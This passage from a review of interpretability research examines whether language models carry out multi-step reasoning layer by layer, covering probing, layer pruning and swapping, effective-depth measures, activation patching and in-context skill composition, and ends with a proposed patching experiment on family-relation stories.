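The same question arises when the hidden variable is a rule that changes during the prompt. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave models a text version of a game with four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". The player answers "left" or "right" to each word and learns whether the answer earned money. From time to time, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A player who understands this can switch every answer after one mistake, while a player who learns each word separately has to make a mistake on each.

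The open models usually failed to switch, showing this kind of inference in 16.2 per cent of sessions. Zeng and Wang compared the activations in those sessions with those in the other sessions, using probes for the current word and for the hidden context, meaning which set of answers was correct. They trained each context probe on some words and tested it on others to see whether the model represented the context the same way for every word.

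The lower layers already represented the word clearly, with little difference between successful and unsuccessful sessions. The context became easier to decode with depth. In the higher layers, the probes transferred to new words with 92 per cent accuracy in successful sessions and 81 per cent in the others. So the model represents the current word before it represents the inferred rule. This is a weaker kind of order than in the antonym task, because the current word is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to infer it.

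The probe results are correlational, but Zeng and Wang also intervened by training the models. They rewarded the models when a change of context shifted their activations in the same direction for every combination of response and outcome, and did not train them to predict the game's text. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2 per cent. The training raised accuracy after a switch by 17 percentage points when applied to the middle layers and by 21 points when applied to the higher layers. In the lower layers, the gain was 5 points, which could have been due to chance.

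These results show that changing the later layers can improve inference. They are weaker evidence of what the original models do, because the training changed the weights and used labels for the hidden context, which the models would otherwise have had to discover. A test closer to the country experiment in Gemma would keep the weights fixed and patch the context representation from one session into another. If the models use that representation, the patch should reverse their answers to all four words at once.

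## What evidence counts against layer-by-layer composition?

The main evidence against layer-by-layer composition is that language models often perform well without some of their layers, and seem to use about the same share of their depth for easy problems as for hard ones. This makes it unlikely that each layer usually handles its own step. However, most of this evidence describes what layers do on average, so it doesn't overturn the causal results on particular two-step tasks.

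### Skipping, swapping and removing layers

Removing a single layer usually doesn't ruin a model's answer, which is evidence that not every layer needs the result of the layer below. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely made a model worse at predicting text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy. Swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that some neighbouring layers can work in either order.

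Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, ran the middle layers of Llama 2 7B in reverse order, in random order, or side by side with their outputs averaged. Layers that run side by side can't use one another's results, yet performance declined only gradually on most benchmarks. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central layer did more damage than skipping them, so the middle layers aren't interchangeable.

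*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites a more drastic experiment, in which Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed little, but it got worse at mathematics.

Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage done by removing parts of a model. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from two 8-billion-weight models and tested them on MMLU. Only the first few layers mattered when scoring compared the probabilities of the given options, but the middle and later layers also mattered when the models had to write an answer. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examines questions that a model could answer in both formats before parts of the network were removed, which is called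 pruning. After pruning, the model could often still pick the right option but no longer produce the answer itself.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that removing just one layer could sharply reduce scores on GSM8K and on programming tasks, while summaries stayed largely intact. A model writes out its reasoning on GSM8K, so the lower scores there could come from worse writing. The researchers therefore also tested 200 short arithmetic problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still caused many errors.

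That is a two-step calculation in one forward pass, and it depends on particular layers. This doesn't show that one layer adds and a later one subtracts, because removing a layer might just corrupt the numbers. But fine-tuning only partly repaired the damage. After the researchers pruned several layers from the same model, they fine-tuned all its remaining weights on GSM8K solutions written by the original model. Its score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent before pruning.

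### Do later layers use earlier results?

A layer can matter for the answer without any later layer building on it. Csordás and colleagues tested this directly in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Most of their tests used only ten random GSM8K examples, although results were similar across the three sizes of Llama they tested.

They first compared the size of each layer's output with the size of the residual stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The stream grows as layers add to it, which would explain a gradual decline but not a sudden drop. The direction of the outputs changed at about the same place. In much of the first half, the outputs tended to cancel what was already in the stream, while in the second half they tended to strengthen it.

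The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed:

relative change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

Here c is the later layer's output in the normal run, c′ is its output with the earlier layer skipped, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the outputs of later layers only slightly, but affected the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. When the researchers skipped layers only at earlier tokens, most of the second half had almost no influence on later tokens. They conclude that these layers mainly refine the prediction for the current token and don't compute results for reuse.

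This leaves room for composition in the first half of the model, where the researchers found that layers may well build on one another. In an 80-layer model, that half has forty layers, which is plenty for two steps. In Biran and colleagues' study of two-hop questions, both the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop) and the final answer were readable by about layer 35 of the 80-layer LLaMA 3 model.

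The result for the second half of the layers is harder to reconcile with the experiment in which Gemma 2 turned a hidden country into its capital. The heads that carried the country were in layer 24 of 46, so the step from country to capital took place in the second half. Csordás and colleagues may have missed a few decisive heads. They recorded the largest change across tokens and prompts, rather than the average, to catch layers that matter only occasionally. But they measured the change in a layer's whole output, and two heads could supply a crucial fact without changing the length or direction of that output much. The ten mathematics problems may also never have required such a fact.

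Song and colleagues found that removing certain individual heads from the last layer of Qwen3-8B reduced its accuracy on GSM8K by about 60 percentage points, while removing most of the others had little effect. No later layer can use what the last layer computes, so these heads can't be passing on an intermediate answer within a forward pass. They may instead be essential for writing each step correctly.

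Qwen 3 32B didn't fit the general pattern. Its early layers seemed to work independently and accumulate information, and the model began to combine it across tokens only around layer 40.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that composes one step per layer should need more layers for longer problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e:

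d = Σ ℓ·e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If a harder problem raises the last effect to 3, the score becomes 28/12 ≈ 2.3. The researchers used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

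This is a failure of a natural prediction, but the test could easily miss composition. The score includes only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out a second step that a model carries out at the final position just before answering. It also averages each layer's effect over all the layers above it, which dilutes a strong effect on just one of them. Solutions to MATH problems are written out in steps, so a harder problem may take more tokens without taking more layers per token. MQuAKE questions have only two to four hops, and a model that combines hops in pairs needs just one more round for four hops than for two.

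*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Versions trained to write long chains of thought used no more of their depth than the originals. This suggests that such training improves reasoning by making better use of written steps, not by using more of the layers in each forward pass.

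Hu and colleagues estimated the share of layers in use in three ways. One finds where layers switch from cancelling to strengthening the stream. The other two use the logit lens to find where the prediction comes close to the final one, judged either by all its probabilities or by its five most likely tokens. For the instruction-tuned model with 14 billion weights, they found:

| Measure | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) |
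|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from cancelling to strengthening | 58% | 69% | 65% |
| Logit lens, all probabilities | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 96% | 96% | 96% |

"Effective depth" varies more with the measure used than with the task, so it isn't yet a well-defined quantity. The first measure was somewhat higher for mathematics in all three 14-billion-weight models, but no higher for competition problems than for school ones. The measures can also be unstable. In one small model, the second measure gave 7 per cent on GSM8K and 89 per cent on AIME.

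Averaging over every token of an answer may also hide differences between tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the first token of a multi-token answer needs more layers than the rest. For example, a name is easy to complete once the model has written the start of it.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this problem by using single-token answers. Each story gives a chain of two to ten family relations and ends with an incomplete sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", which the model must complete with "grandson". They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion weights and found limited evidence that longer chains use more layers.

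In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. The comparison is imperfect. When a model rarely solves long stories, its accuracy on them rises so little that it may only seem to solve them later.

Curth and colleagues also used activation patching. They changed one relation in a story, restored the original activation at one position and layer, and checked whether the original answer returned. In longer stories, information generally moved from the changed word to other positions at an earlier layer, which gave the model more layers to combine it with the rest. But the pretrained models did not combine the relations in a consistent order, which is hard to reconcile with working through the chain one hop at a time.

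When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories from the task, however, right answers appeared at later layers for longer chains, especially in the larger models. These models also spread the work over many more of their layers. But they lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When a lighter method adjusted only the attention blocks, the models kept their language ability and could still handle longer chains, but right answers appeared at about the same layer whatever the length of the chain.

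Csordás and colleagues had seen a similar contrast. Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, while fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model made only a marginal difference. The effect was strongest in a design that reuses the same layers, so results from ordinary transformers may not apply to a partly looped model such as GPT-6 Astra. Transformers can learn to use more depth for longer problems, but training on general text seems to encourage this only weakly. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model has to keep some layers free for other work, such as assembling tokens into words.

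### What do extra layers add?

Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after allowing for width. This finding doesn't show whether the extra layers carry out extra steps.

One study compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, it trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 7 of the smaller model would correspond roughly to layer 12 of the larger one. The larger model therefore seems to spread similar computations over more layers.

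This comparison covers only one pair of models. It is evidence against the idea that added layers perform new steps at the end, but not against composition itself. If both models found an antonym a third of the way through their layers and capitalised it two thirds of the way through, their layers would match in the same way.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose that most extra layers reduce error by averaging. If ℓ layers each attempt roughly the same transformation and make independent errors, the error in their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√ℓ. Near the best prediction, the loss grows with the square of the error, so this part of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ.

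The researchers fitted the following formula to about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study the effects of size:

L = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

Here m is the model's width, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. The estimate for β was 1.2 ± 0.3, consistent with the value of 1 that averaging predicts. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers also changed the stream by similar amounts for 99.6 per cent of tokens, and deeper Pythia models made smaller changes per layer. The researchers found the same patterns in simple networks they trained to imitate a deeper network with unrelated layers.

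Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same curve. Their measurements also come from ordinary text, where few tokens require two dependent steps, and the size of an update doesn't show what it contains. The measurements don't rule out a weaker form of composition, in which groups of similar layers do different jobs. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", Pythia-12B seemed to use an earlier group of layers to recall facts about the landmark and a later group to extract "Seattle".

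Such groups would explain how a model could find an antonym in one group of layers and capitalise it in the next, yet lose little when a researcher deletes any single layer. A deeper model would have larger groups and make fewer mistakes, but it would not be able to carry out more steps.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of depth on performance more directly in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. They found that depth helps models combine familiar elements in new ways, but that the benefit of adding layers soon diminishes. Csordás and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as finding that depth doesn't help.

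Adding layers normally makes a model bigger, so Petty and colleagues narrowed the feedforward blocks to compensate. They compared models of different depths at 41, 134 and 374 million weights, then fine-tuned them on four language tasks. Deeper models generally did better on new combinations, even when the researchers compared them with shallower models at points in pretraining where both predicted text equally well. But on three of the tasks, accuracy levelled off after two to six layers.

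Results for each type of new combination are more informative than the average. On a task that translates sentences into logical formulas, depth mainly helped with familiar words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence when the training data had it only as the subject. Even the deep models in the largest size class consistently failed on new structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training. If extra layers let a model process more levels of a sentence's tree, they should have helped most with these structures. However, the models were small and may never have learned a rule for nesting that extra layers could repeat.

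### Composing skills from separate examples

A model may also fail to compose because it doesn't recognise which skills the task requires it to combine. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine composite tasks with 12 open models, from Llama 7B to Llama 3.3 70B. Their prompts mixed demonstrations of the whole task with demonstrations of its parts.

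In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words". The prompt might show that "* Dry Lie" gives "Wet Stand", that "Sad Less #" gives "Less Sad" and that "* Eager Proud #" gives "Humble Listless". The model then has to turn "* Rich Humble #" into "Proud Poor". The models learned opposites in pretraining, but they can infer what the symbols mean only from the prompt.

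Adding examples of the composite task improved accuracy, but adding examples of the simple tasks that make it up generally reduced it. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5 per cent when the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and did so more often as examples of that operation became more common. They seemed to match the query to similar-looking examples, largely by their symbols. When the researchers replaced the symbols in the composite examples and the query with unrelated ones, adding simple examples made little difference.

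Writing out the intermediate step didn't reliably help. When the prompt had 30 examples of each simple task and two of the composite task, adding worked steps to the composite examples raised average accuracy in seven models and lowered it in five. Some models wrote a correct first step and then applied both operations again in the second step.

Liu and colleagues then labelled the steps and showed where each simple example belonged. An example of opposites became "Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???", while an example of swapping began with the question marks. The table shows average accuracy for four of the models.

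| Model | No steps | Worked steps | Worked and aligned steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B | 56.2% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Eleven of the 12 models did better with aligned steps than with prompts without steps. Many of the failures therefore came from not assigning the demonstrations to the right step, rather than from an inability to carry out the operations.

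The researchers' theory offers a reason why alignment should help. Suppose each of ten steps has 100 possible functions. Learning the whole chain from inputs and outputs takes a number of examples proportional to 10·ln 100 + ln(1/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. If the learner knows which examples belong to which step, each step takes a number proportional to ln 100 + ln(10/δ). With δ at 5 per cent, the first expression is about 49 and the second about 10. As in the earlier theories of chain of thought, the reduction comes from learning each step separately.

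These results don't contradict Yang and colleagues' findings on composite tasks, because Yang and colleagues' prompts contained only demonstrations of the whole task. With 60 simple examples and two composite ones, a model that matches the query to the most common kind of demonstration will answer incorrectly even if it can compose. Llama 2 70B still got 80.8 per cent right without any worked steps. The test also provides little evidence about layers, since swapping two words and replacing them with their opposites can happen in either order. It does show that models don't reliably build a new composite skill from its parts, although Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time.

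### An experiment to separate the explanations

Curth and colleagues' family stories would be a good basis for a decisive test, but the patch should replace an intermediate answer instead of a word in the prompt. In one story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is Stella's son and Jim is Gregory's son. The model must work out that Gregory is Kenneth's son before it can conclude that Jim is Kenneth's grandson. In a second story, Ruth is Mark's mother, Paul is Ruth's son and Anna is Paul's daughter, so Paul is Mark's brother and Anna is Mark's niece.

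Researchers could take the activation from the second story in which "brother" is most visible and insert it at the same layer and position in the first story, as Khandelwal and Pavlick did with antonyms. The answer "nephew" would show that later layers apply the remaining step to the inserted word. "Niece" would suggest that the activation already contained the final answer, and "grandson" would suggest that the model doesn't use the intermediate answer at that point.

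Repeating the patch at every layer, with longer chains, would show whether each new intermediate answer takes effect at a later layer than the one before it. Deleting layers between the patch and the output would then test whether one layer or a group of similar layers performs the final step. If one layer does, deleting it should stop the model from producing "nephew". If a group does, deleting any one of its layers should have little effect, but deleting the whole group should stop that answer.

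Running the same test on a shallow and a deep model from one family would show whether extra layers allow longer chains or only make short ones more reliable. Both models would first have to solve the unpatched stories consistently, and many of the pretrained models in Curth and colleagues' study could not.
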